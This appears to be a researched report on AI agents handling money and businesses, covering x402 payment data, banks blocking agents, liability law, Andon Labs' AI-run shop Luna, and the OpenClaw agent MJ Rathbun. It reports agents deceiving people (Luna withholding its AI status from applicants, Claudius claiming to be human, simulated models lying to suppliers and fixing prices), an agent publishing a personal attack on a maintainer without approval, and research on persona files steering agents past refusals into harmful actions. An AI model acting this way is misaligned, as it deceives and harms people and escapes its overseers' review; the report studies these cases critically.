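Ant's guarantee is the most unusual entry in the table because it covers instructions the agent misreads as well as attacks by outsiders. It also gives Ant a financial reason to catch errors. Its value to a business will depend on how Ant distinguishes a misread instruction from a badly written one.

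PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents may need only permission to spend, while the money stays in the company's central accounts. This seems right for an agent with an operator. The company can withdraw permissions in one place. If it had instead distributed the money among fifty agents, it would have to recover it from each one. The argument doesn't apply to an agent with no company behind it, for which a wallet may be the only option.

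### How much of the x402 traffic is real

About six months after the launch, x402's developers announced that the protocol had processed more than 100 million payments. The payments appear on public blockchains, so outsiders can examine them. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments on Base, the blockchain Coinbase set up, over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They were worth $44.1 million in total, an average of about 32 cents each.

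A large number of payments is easy to fake because facilitators cover the network fees. The team estimated that anyone could reproduce the entire count for about $356,000 in fees. High speed and identical amounts don't reveal fakes, because a genuine agent also pays quickly and repeatedly, so the team traced whether the money ever left the group of wallets it came from.

| Kind of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
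|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money went round a closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to one group of linked wallets | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the money went outside any group the team could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves and then stopped within two seconds of one another on 28 November 2025. In another case, an operator funded 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single hub. The hub returned 98% of the money to its source.

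At most $20.3 million of the total could have been genuine purchases, and only $187,861 can be shown to have gone from outside payers to services in x402's main catalogue. Real trade was therefore between about $670 and $72,000 a day. The upper figure is generous because it includes all internal payments, only some of which may be a platform's bookkeeping for real customers. The lower figure omits sellers who never joined the catalogue.

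The catalogue suggests there were few buyers. Its 25,163 offers on Base had only 811 recipients between them, and 249 of those recipients had ever earned $10 or more. When the team contacted the 910 websites listed, just over half still replied with a price.

None of these figures shows how much AI agents spent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of another blockchain system for agents, points out that an x402 payment looks like any other authorised USDC transfer, so the record doesn't show whether a simple script or a language model made it. Card purchases made with AP2 don't appear on a public ledger, so there is no comparable count of them.

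### How banks responded in autumn 2026

Agents have been using customers' logins to get into bank accounts, as Perplexity's Assistant did with Amazon accounts. In mid-October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said within one week that outside agents could not move customers' money. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Schwab was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week.

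Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that banks had already found agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a login, which breaks most banks' rules. Some agents had phoned call centres or seemed to act without instructions. These reports come from unnamed sources. A spokesperson for Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

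One bank executive told Mills that it was hard to distinguish an agent that the customer had authorised from one that had broken in. Amazon's records have the same problem, but a mistaken bank transfer can cost far more than an order for twelve boxes of paper.

Most of the banks allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it, so an agent can see a balance but can't spend it. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is working on liability rules with agent developers. JPMorgan says it will block outside agents until its own protective tools are ready.

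Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents away from deposits. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes a warning from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that agents could automatically move idle cash from US current accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

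The security concern is still real, because banks cannot tell whose orders an agent is following, but it doesn't require a complete ban on transfers. A bank could let agents move money only between accounts in the customer's own name. This would prevent many thefts while still allowing the transfers that cost banks their cheap deposits. JPMorgan is developing its own cash-moving service.

Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. Officials think the law may need to be clearer about how a customer authorises an autonomous system and who is liable when it makes a mistake.

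### Contracts and unauthorised payments

US law already has rules for contracts that software makes. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. The drafters had simple programs in mind, but their official comments mention software that learns and leave courts free to apply the definition to it.

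A federal law of 2000, the E-SIGN Act, also recognises these contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A customer who sends an agent to buy shoes therefore can't usually escape the contract by proving that she never saw the basket. She has a better argument if the agent bought something she had forbidden, and a much better one if the seller planted the instruction that led to the purchase. The 1999 Act also lets people undo some of their own mistakes, such as typing 12 for 1, when they deal with another party's automated system, but it doesn't extend this right to mistakes by their own agents.

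Regulation E, the federal rule for consumers' debit cards and electronic transfers, separately covers whether the bank must refund her. It protects her if someone else takes money without authority and she gets no benefit from it. Her loss is limited to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card or login within two business days. But if she gave the card or login to another person, she is generally responsible for what that person does with it, even if they exceed her instructions, until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

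The rule was written for human helpers. If hidden text on a web page causes her agent to send $500 to a thief, a court could compare the agent to a relative who went beyond her instructions, and she would probably bear the loss. It could treat the agent as her tool and the payment as one that a swindler persuaded her to make, which would also usually leave her with the loss. Or it could decide that the thief had in effect taken over her login, and the bank would then have to refund most of the money. The last comparison fits an injected payment best, because the thief chose the amount and the recipient, but it doesn't fit an agent that misread her request.

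Credit cards offer more protection. Federal law limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, although a card lent to an agent may not count as unauthorised use. She can also dispute a charge if the shop did not deliver the goods as agreed, for example if it sent the wrong shoes. If her agent ordered the wrong shoes, she has to rely on the shop's returns policy. These consumer rules mostly don't protect business accounts, so a guarantee like Ant's is more valuable to a business. If she pays from a wallet that she or her agent controls, she has no bank to ask for a refund.

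PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, explains that an AI system is not a legal person in the US. It can't own property or owe a debt, and a court can't order it to pay damages. An agent may control the key to a wallet, but the money in it legally belongs to someone else.

A victim therefore has to find a person or company to sue, such as the user, the developer or the platform's operator. Which of them is liable depends on what each did and on the contracts between them, and providers' terms often limit what a customer can recover. A company could own the agent's wallet and accept liability for the agent's debts, but then the company would be paying, not the agent. If nobody can find out who set up the agent or funded its wallet, the victim may have no one to sue, even with a good claim.

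## Luna, the agent that manages a shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how AI agents behave, has had an agent called Luna running a shop since April 2026. Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices, and it hired the counter staff. Andon Labs owns the business and the money in its bank account, so anyone Luna wrongs can complain to the company.

The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease in the expensive Cow Hollow district at $7,500 a month. They put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April with Luna running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) still named that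 model in August. TechFeed, summarising an August article in The Decoder, named the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, so Andon Labs may have changed the model.

Luna watches the shop through security cameras, emails suppliers and messages the staff on Slack, a workplace chat service. A second agent, Wren, handles phone calls. Luna told Sherwood News, in *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, that it uses Stripe for payments, Square for the checkout and Gusto for staff records. These services are designed for companies, which routinely let several employees use one account. Luna has therefore met fewer barriers than Ash did when trying to open an email account, though it still can't register on discussion sites. It pays by card instead of through AP2 or x402.

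### Choosing and pricing the stock

Luna designed the shop's brand, commissioned a mural and searched the web for goods. It ordered candles, granola, games and books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about the dangers of AI. It bought so many candles that they became the main joke in the press coverage. A visitor in April found four copies of a book about mushrooms and two boxes of an imitation Connect Four. Felix Johnson, a staff member, called the selection "very all over the place".

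Luna placed many of these orders alone. Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, which Luna wrote 13 days after the opening, cites orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved first. A Hacker News user had asked for logs separating the agent's decisions from human ones, and the post gives these examples instead. An agent's account of its own work is weak evidence, as Ash's reports showed, but the founders also say that Luna did most of the work after they signed the lease.

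Some orders went wrong because Luna did not check whether the shop needed the goods. It bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It kept reordering bottled water until Leah Stamm of Andon Labs told it to think about whether the shop should stock any. Luna then cancelled the order and offered free tap water.

Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront in California, probably because of a location menu on the business directory Yelp, where Afghanistan would come near the top of an alphabetical list. This looks like the kind of small interface error that computer-use benchmarks measure, but nothing stopped Luna from acting on it. Luna also could not draw the shop's logo, a smiling moon, the same way twice. The faces on the mural and the merchandise don't match, and some of the printed ones came out as plain circles.

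Luna's stated target is a margin of about 35%. It paid $162 for a tungsten cube and priced it at $225, a margin of 28%. A mug costs $28 and a handful of pistachios $14. The New York Times found these prices steep even for San Francisco. Luna did set them above cost, which an earlier retail agent did not always do.

### Twenty interviews

Luna worked out that it needed people to open the shop each day. Andon Labs' own employees did this at first, while Luna advertised for staff on Indeed and other job sites. Luna invited 20 candidates to a phone interview, and the founders watched without intervening (Leib, 2026, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*).

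The interviews took place over Google Meet and lasted five to 15 minutes, with Luna doing most of the talking. According to RetailWire, Luna offered jobs to about half the applicants, sometimes after about three minutes. It also turned down people with computer science backgrounds because they had never worked in a shop. The founders had expected them to be good fits, but retail experience seems a reasonable criterion for a shop job.

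Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. The New York Times counted three people on the staff in April: Johnson, who earned $24 an hour, and two women, who earned $22. Luna said Johnson was paid more because he had more experience. None of the three gets health benefits, and Luna did not answer when the Times asked why. SFist covered the pay gap in *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026), but three people are too few to show whether the agent treats men and women differently.

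### What applicants knew

The job advertisement did not mention that the manager was an AI. Luna said that disclosing it "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". In interviews, Luna admitted to being an AI when asked, but did not always bring it up. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, one employee said her interview had gone smoothly until Luna revealed near the end that it was an AI, which she found jarring.

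Luna's reason for withholding the information is a good argument for disclosing it. If it would put applicants off, it matters to them, and they should know it before they spend time on an interview. Answering honestly when asked protects only those who already suspect something. The founders describe the hiring as an experiment and don't recommend it as a way to run a business, but the applicants were looking for real jobs. Andon Labs could have solved this without improving the model, by adding a fixed sentence to the advertisement and a recorded announcement to the start of each call.

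The AI was no secret to customers. An Andon Market web page from this spring or later advertises "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and attributes a quotation to "Luna, Owner", but Andon Labs owns the shop. In a call with Sherwood News, Luna correctly said that the shop belonged to Andon Labs, then later said that staff who formed a union would bargain with it because it was the owner. A worker who believed the later answer would take a pay dispute to Luna, which cannot sign a contract.

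Luna had also promised to call the Sherwood News reporter back, although it can only receive calls. When the reporter pointed this out, Luna apologised and blamed its own poor briefing of Wren. Other callers had received the same promise.

### The lost rota and the forgotten handbook

The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. RetailWire, citing Business Insider, reports that this happened on opening day instead. Later in April, further scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

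Over a period of months, Luna failed to enforce its own rule on lateness. Before hiring anyone, it had written a staff handbook that impressed the founders. According to TechFeed's summary, the handbook required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna recorded only six of the late arrivals, and responded with warnings and extra training.

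Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it in August to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

Pirate Wires reports that Andon Labs announced the dismissal as the first known case of an AI boss firing a person. The announcement overstates Luna's part in the decision. Luna had stored the rule and had information about the lateness, but did not connect the two until somebody asked. A simple program that counted late arrivals would have flagged the problem on the third one. An OpenClaw agent's notes can similarly go unused.

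Opinions of Luna as a boss differ. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a clerk who spoke to the magazine IEEE Spectrum called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. He sometimes ignores its requests to check something in the back, because this would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asks him to pick it up. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes workers who found being managed by an AI "nauseating and disgusting".

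### Buying something from Luna

When the shop opened, its goods had no price tags. A customer picks up a telephone receiver, tells Luna what they want, hears the price and pays by card. This isn't technically necessary, but the founders arranged it so that people would have to deal with the AI. Many customers use the call to haggle.

Luna was offline when John Torous and Jill Noorily, from the digital psychiatry division of a Boston hospital, visited the shop in June. The employee on duty could not sell them anything because staff did not have permission to take payment. Torous and Noorily then spent about two weeks trying to buy mugs by email. Payment links failed, Luna's instructions contradicted one another, and some of their messages got no reply. When the mugs finally arrived, they were broken.

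In most shops, a clerk can take cash when the till breaks down. Andon Labs had a person in the shop who could have done the same, but that person wasn't authorized to. The checkout worked for a reporter from the local news site SFGate in September, although Luna first misheard "Olipop", a brand of soda, as "lollipop".

### Sales and losses

| Date in 2026 | Reported figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
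| Late April | $13,000 lost since opening | The Star |
| 23 April | About $2,000 in sales and $15,000 spent on stock | Leib |
| Mid-August | Some sales, but no profit | The Next Web |
| Mid-September | $60,000 left of the original $100,000 | Slashdot, quoting SFGate |

The shop was still open in mid-September. Luna had predicted in April that the shop would make a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

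The two April figures may come from the same calculation, since $15,000 of stock minus $2,000 of sales is $13,000. If so, the reported loss left out rent and wages and counted all the unsold candles as worthless.

The September balance is also hard to interpret. Five months' rent is $37,500. The shop's website lists 56 opening hours a week, so one clerk at $22 an hour would have cost about $27,000 over 22 weeks. With the first $15,000 of stock, these costs total nearly $80,000, but the account had fallen by only $40,000. Sales are unlikely to have covered the difference, because SFGate reports that revenue was far below even the cost of running the model. Andon Labs probably pays some of the bills from other funds, in which case the shop has lost more than the balance suggests.

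### What Andon Labs still does

Andon Labs holds the lease and formally employs the staff. Luna could not do either in its own name because it is not a legal person. As Andon Labs employees, the staff have guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgement.

Luna has to ask people at the company, whom it calls the Board, before changing the opening hours, spending a large sum or altering a policy. It also asks them for help when its tools fail, as it did in April when a checkout tool stopped working. Petersson says the company would step in to prevent an illegal or unethical decision. Luna's account of its routine orders, if correct, contradicts the SFGate reporter's conclusion that humans have to approve every decision it makes. Stamm once criticised Luna for seeking approval of pricing and stock decisions it should have made itself.

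Luna does most of its routine work unattended and has an operator close by for everything else. The Next Web writes that every important decision so far has followed a human prompt. The dismissal fits that claim, but the hiring contradicts it if the founders only watched.

### From a simulated vending machine to a café

Andon Labs started with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business over a long period. The model sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and sometimes competes with other agents. Andon Labs repeats the simulation hundreds of times for each model, which it cannot do with a shop.

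In 2025, Andon Labs partnered with Anthropic on Project Vend. An agent called Claudius, using Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small snack shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month, according to VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* (2025). Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for less than they cost, and it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. By August, Andon Labs had seven machines in various offices. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs a fee to restock the machines.

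Project Vend's second phase used a newer model, and the business mostly stopped having weeks when it lost money. But the agent also got better software for tracking stock, customers and payments, so the improvement can't all be due to the model. Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts and impostors. In another trial, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded Claude to give away the entire stock of a vending machine it was running.

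The manager of the Stockholm café, which opened in mid-April 2026, is Mona, an agent that runs on another company's model, Google's Gemini. Mona dealt with Swedish permit applications and hired baristas after phone interviews, and the café passed a labour inspection, according to Fortune. Mona's purchasing was as odd as Luna's. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

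Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Mona's mistakes suggest that poor purchasing is not unique to Claude. A fault in the software around the model could still explain the poor purchasing, because Andon Labs built that software for both agents.

Over about a year, these agents went from stocking a snack machine to recruiting staff and dealing with public authorities. Their understanding of their own abilities and identity improved less, with Claudius claiming to have a blazer and Luna to own a shop.

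In the simulation, models also behaved in ways that nobody has reported from the real shop. Petersson told Sources that Claude models lied to suppliers, invented competitors' quotes and fixed prices with rival agents far more often than other leading models. GPT-5.5 was almost entirely honest and won a round of the competition by charging less. A more capable shop manager could therefore make better purchases and still cause its owner legal trouble, since price-fixing is a crime.

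### Missing strategy or a distorted test

Backlund explains the losses by saying that Luna can do "all of those tasks individually" but may lack some strategic ability needed to make a profit. The shop's stock supports this, since an order for candles can make sense on its own while the shop still ends up with too many candles and no clear reason for customers to return.

The handbook suggests that Luna also has trouble remembering its earlier decisions. It did well at writing the handbook, which was a single task, but to apply it Luna only had to remember in July what it had decided in April. The rota is similar. Better records and automatic reminders might fix a good part of what Backlund calls strategy, though Luna would still need to find out what people on Union Street want to buy.

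Critics say the shop is a poor test of business ability because people visit it to see the AI. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes it as part shop and part social experiment, and SFist suggests that publicity may have been the main aim. In a blog post, Luna concedes that novelty attracts visitors but answers that curiosity brings people in only once. By September the curiosity seemed to have worn off. SFGate's reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. When IEEE Spectrum interviewed the clerk about an hour into his shift, he had seen two customers, who took free pins and stickers and bought nothing.

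Novelty probably raised the early sales, but the founders' choices also lowered them. Customers had to have a phone conversation to learn a price or pay. The founders also chose the premises and agreed the rent before Luna had any say. Rent and one clerk's wages come to about $12,800 a month. At Luna's target margin of 35%, the shop would have to sell nearly $37,000 of goods a month to cover just those two costs, or about 44 of its $28 mugs a day. It sold about $2,000 worth in its first two weeks. An experienced shopkeeper might have struggled too, or refused the lease, and no human-run shop with the same budget exists for comparison.

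The loss is therefore weak evidence about Luna's commercial judgement. The painter in Afghanistan, the forgotten handbook and the promised phone calls are better evidence, because they would have been mistakes however many customers the shop had. But they all come from one agent, and probably mostly from a model that Anthropic has since surpassed.

Andon Labs now wants other people to run such trials. In September it announced Pion, the platform behind its own businesses, as a research preview with a waiting list. Pion gives persistent agents access to email, phone, banking and a browser so that they can run a company. Backlund's explanation would be tested much better by a few dozen ordinary firms using Pion, with customers who hadn't read about them in the news, than by Andon Market.

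## MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking the character of Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer. Shambaugh had no company like Andon Labs to complain to. The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the article appeared.

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Maintainers decide which changes go into the library, which people download about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains that poor contributions written with AI had been taking up the volunteers' time. Matplotlib therefore required every new piece of code to have a human contributor who could show that they understood it.

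### The refusal and the post

The agent, using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, offered matplotlib a small change that it measured as cutting the time for one calculation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request, noting that the task was for human contributors. According to his *More Things Have Happened*, he had written it up as an exercise for newcomers, which took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

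According to the agent's own log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), it next looked up Shambaugh's record on GitHub and found at least seven accepted changes of the same type. One of them had saved 25%, and the agent called it hypocrisy to refuse its own change, which saved 36%. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words that blamed the refusal on prejudice and insecurity, uploaded it to its website, and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The link didn't work, so the agent replaced the comment. It recorded "Research is weaponizable" as one of its lessons.

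Willison (2026) noted on 12 February that the agent had published an apology but was still sending code to other projects. The attack stayed online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. It admitted that AI had fabricated them and took the article down, and the reporter apologised.

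Shambaugh's *Forensics and More Fallout* reconstructs the agent's activity from GitHub's records. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in, and the code request and the apology also fall within that period. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked for it to be switched off, and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account then became inactive.

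### An operator who told the agent not to ask

Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward* reproduces much of the operator's account. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" to find out whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so that a mistake could not leak the operator's personal data. This setup did not protect the people the agent dealt with. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

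On the operator's instructions, the agent scheduled its own jobs to check for mentions on GitHub, look for projects, submit changes and answer comments. It also had to set up a website and blog often about its work, so the operator could read about it there instead of receiving messages. The operator therefore supervised the agent through a public blog and would not see an attack on someone before the public could.

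Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent passed on the angry reactions to its post about Shambaugh, the operator told it to act more professionally.

### How a persona file can lead to an attack

None of the instructions the operator disclosed told the agent to attack anyone. Its persona file, SOUL.md, described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule" were instructions not to be an asshole and not to leak private information, with everything else described as "fair game".

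A model given a persona tends to produce what such a character would plausibly do next. Shambaugh rejected the agent's work because it was an AI, which put this character in a dispute with a human. It could respond on its blog, because the operator had ordered it to post about its GitHub activity and had told it not to ask first. Under OpenClaw's default rules, an agent should ask before taking public actions that its user did not request, but this operator had requested frequent public posts. The last lesson listed in the agent's log is "Fight back", which is close to "Don't stand down" in the persona file. This similarity supports the persona explanation but doesn't prove it, since another model with the same file might have moved on to the next project.

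It is unclear who wrote the file. It included an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator could not tell which model had added or changed "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a technology forum, the operator guessed that the file had changed after the agent spent time on Moltbook. Shambaugh takes spelling mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God" as signs of a human author and some smoother lines as signs of an AI. But *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a paper about a different agent, reproduces a persona file with nearly the same, slightly fuller lines about swearing and hedging. Some of the wording therefore probably came from a template that people were sharing, not from the operator or the agent.

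Two experiments show how much such files can change an agent's conduct. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Four of them differed from a default agent only in SOUL.md. The agent with an argumentative persona used 32.7 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 10.8 for the default agent. When the researchers changed the model instead, the rate was between 13.6 and 20.2. The persona also changed the average message length, from 9 words for a terse persona to 261 for an explanatory one.

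The team had only one agent for each persona, and the message that woke these agents included an instruction to act on their SOUL.md, which probably strengthened the effect. The team also counted words like "but" and "however" as disagreements. The experiment therefore shows that the file sets an agent's tone, but not that it can cause an attack.

*CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) listed 1,590 harmful actions that an agent could take with 473 popular OpenClaw skills, which are installable files that explain how to use a service. For each action, a second model repeatedly rewrote the agent's files to find a version that seemed harmless but led the agent to take that action in a simulation. It found one for 39.2% of the actions, and for at least one action with 75.1% of the skills. In one case, an agent deleted messages in bulk from a workplace chat because its files combined a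 scheduled clean-up with a principle of "Digital Hygiene" that discouraged asking for confirmation.

On a subset of 100 skills, directly ordering the agent to do the harmful thing worked only 1.3% of the time, because it usually refused. This may explain something that puzzled Shambaugh, who had noted that popular chatbots refuse to write such an attack when asked. An agent can write one without being asked if its persona and situation lead it to do so. Nöther and colleagues also found that agents were more dangerous when they ran on a timer than when a user gave them a task, because they tended not to interrupt the user for approval. More than two thirds of the successful versions involved a changed heartbeat checklist.

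These rates come from a deliberate search of up to 125 versions per case on fairly small open models, so they do not show how often an ordinary user's file goes wrong. But thousands of people are inventing personas for their agents, and together they are also trying many versions, more slowly and on real services.

### Autonomous, directed or faked

Did the agent really decide to attack Shambaugh? Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives odds for each.

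| Explanation | His odds | Evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without instruction or review | 75% | Activity day and night; long posts in quick succession, with invented facts and an AI's style; a persona file that fits; an apology and no further attacks |
| The operator ordered the attack or approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator whose account nobody can check; the chance to send messages throughout; six days of silence; possible motives such as attention or trolling |
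| A person wrote it while posing as an AI, or prompted it by hand in a chat | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; evidence of human involvement in many Moltbook accounts |

The 59 hours of activity are strong evidence against the third explanation, since a person would have had to sleep. They are much less useful for distinguishing between the first two, because an operator could have sent one message on Tuesday night and done nothing more, and the record on GitHub would look the same. Willison thought that an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an attack on its own, but pointed out that prompting one to do it is also trivial.

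Most of the evidence that nobody ordered the attack comes from the operator or from a machine the operator controlled. The agent published a copy of its persona file that matches the operator's except for some missing lines at the end, but the operator could have arranged the match. The agent also wrote in GitHub comments that it received guidance only after the incident, though in one of them it also claimed to have deployed itself. The operator's denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.

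The operator's conduct is slightly better evidence. An operator who wanted to make trouble would have had little reason to let the agent apologise and then leave everyone else alone, or to expect that a dispute over a few microseconds would become news. Someone launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within about two hours of the story spreading, which suggests a motive, but Shambaugh thinks outsiders were probably responsible. His 75% figure is a reasonable but informal estimate.

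Better records may still exist. OpenClaw's session history would show any order to attack, although an operator could edit it before handing it over. The provider whose model wrote the post would also have received the persona file and the conversation up to that point, and the operator could not have altered any copy the provider kept.

### Who was posting on Moltbook

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to tell from the timing of posts alone whether Moltbook agents were acting by themselves. An agent that posts only on a timer should leave similar gaps between posts, while a person who steps in makes the gaps uneven. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of its gaps by their average, so an account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and above 1 as human-influenced.

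Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. Li also traced six phenomena that had made Moltbook famous, such as the agents' lobster-themed religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. The percentages count accounts, not posts, and a human-influenced account can belong to a real agent whose operator sometimes tells it what to write. The study therefore does not show, as Shambaugh says it does, that 54% of the activity came from humans posing as bots.

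Li was able to check the method after a security failure took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, because every account then needed a person to log it in again. Accounts with uneven timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, compared with 36.9% overall, which suggests that their operators were paying closer attention. But promotional language and similar clues in the posts showed no relation to the timing scores. A faulty scheduler can also make an agent's timing uneven.

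People could also post on Moltbook without an agent. Security researchers found that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. 404 Media found that its exposed database let anyone post as any agent. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that many of the most popular X posts about the site were fake.

This is a good reason to doubt dramatic stories about agents, but it reveals little about Rathbun. The timing method suits an agent that posts on a schedule, but much of Rathbun's GitHub activity was replies to people. When Shambaugh plotted that activity by time of day, the chart seemed mainly to show when American users were awake.

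### What each party could have done

The operator was in the best position to prevent the attack. They knew the agent published without review, and they could have read its persona file at any time. They may not have foreseen this post, but once the agent told them about the reaction to it, they could have taken the post down, blocked the agent's access to the blog or switched off the machine.

No one has disclosed which provider's model wrote the post. The agent switched between providers, so none of them saw all of its activity. But a model needs the relevant text to write a reply, so one company probably processed both the maintainer's refusal and the attack. That company could have trained its model not to write such attacks, or closed the operator's account after a complaint. Detecting the attack in advance would have been harder, because a harsh post about a maintainer's decision can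 be legitimate criticism. If the model was an open one running on private hardware, its developer could not have intervened at all.

OpenClaw's developers didn't know this agent existed and couldn't turn it off, but they wrote a default persona file that encourages agents to have opinions and to rewrite the file as they learn. They could have made the software require approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person. An operator could remove that check because the software is open source, but would have to do it deliberately, and that would be useful evidence later.

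GitHub hosted the matplotlib project, the agent's account and its blog. It had no particular reason to notice an angry post before the story spread, but it could have removed the post within minutes of a complaint. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users publish, so a claim against GitHub for damages would probably fail.

Shapira and colleagues describe two legal grounds for holding companies that develop AI applications responsible. Product liability would make a developer pay for harm caused by a defective design, and a company could lose profits it made unfairly at other people's expense under the law of unjust enrichment. Both grounds work better against a company that sells a product than against the developers of a free program.

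### "I did not tell it to"

The operator's main defence was that they had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. If that is true, how much it would help them depends on the legal claim.

A person can be negligent without ordering the harm, like a driver who parks on a hill without setting the handbrake. The California Legislature's analysis of a recent AI bill restates the general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. Here, ordinary care would have meant reading the agent's posts before they were published, or at least those that named someone, which would have taken a few minutes a day.

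The law doesn't usually require a person to foresee exactly how harm will come about. That would weaken any defence by the operator that nobody had seen an agent do this before, although Shambaugh knew of no earlier case. An agent with a combative persona, a public blog and orders not to ask was quite likely to publish something unfair about somebody. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may regard an AI's unexpected behaviour as a foreseeable result of weak safeguards.

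The defence is even weaker for the six days after the attack, when the operator knew about the post and left it online. The agent argued in a GitHub comment that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. This is wrong, since an operator can turn the agent off.

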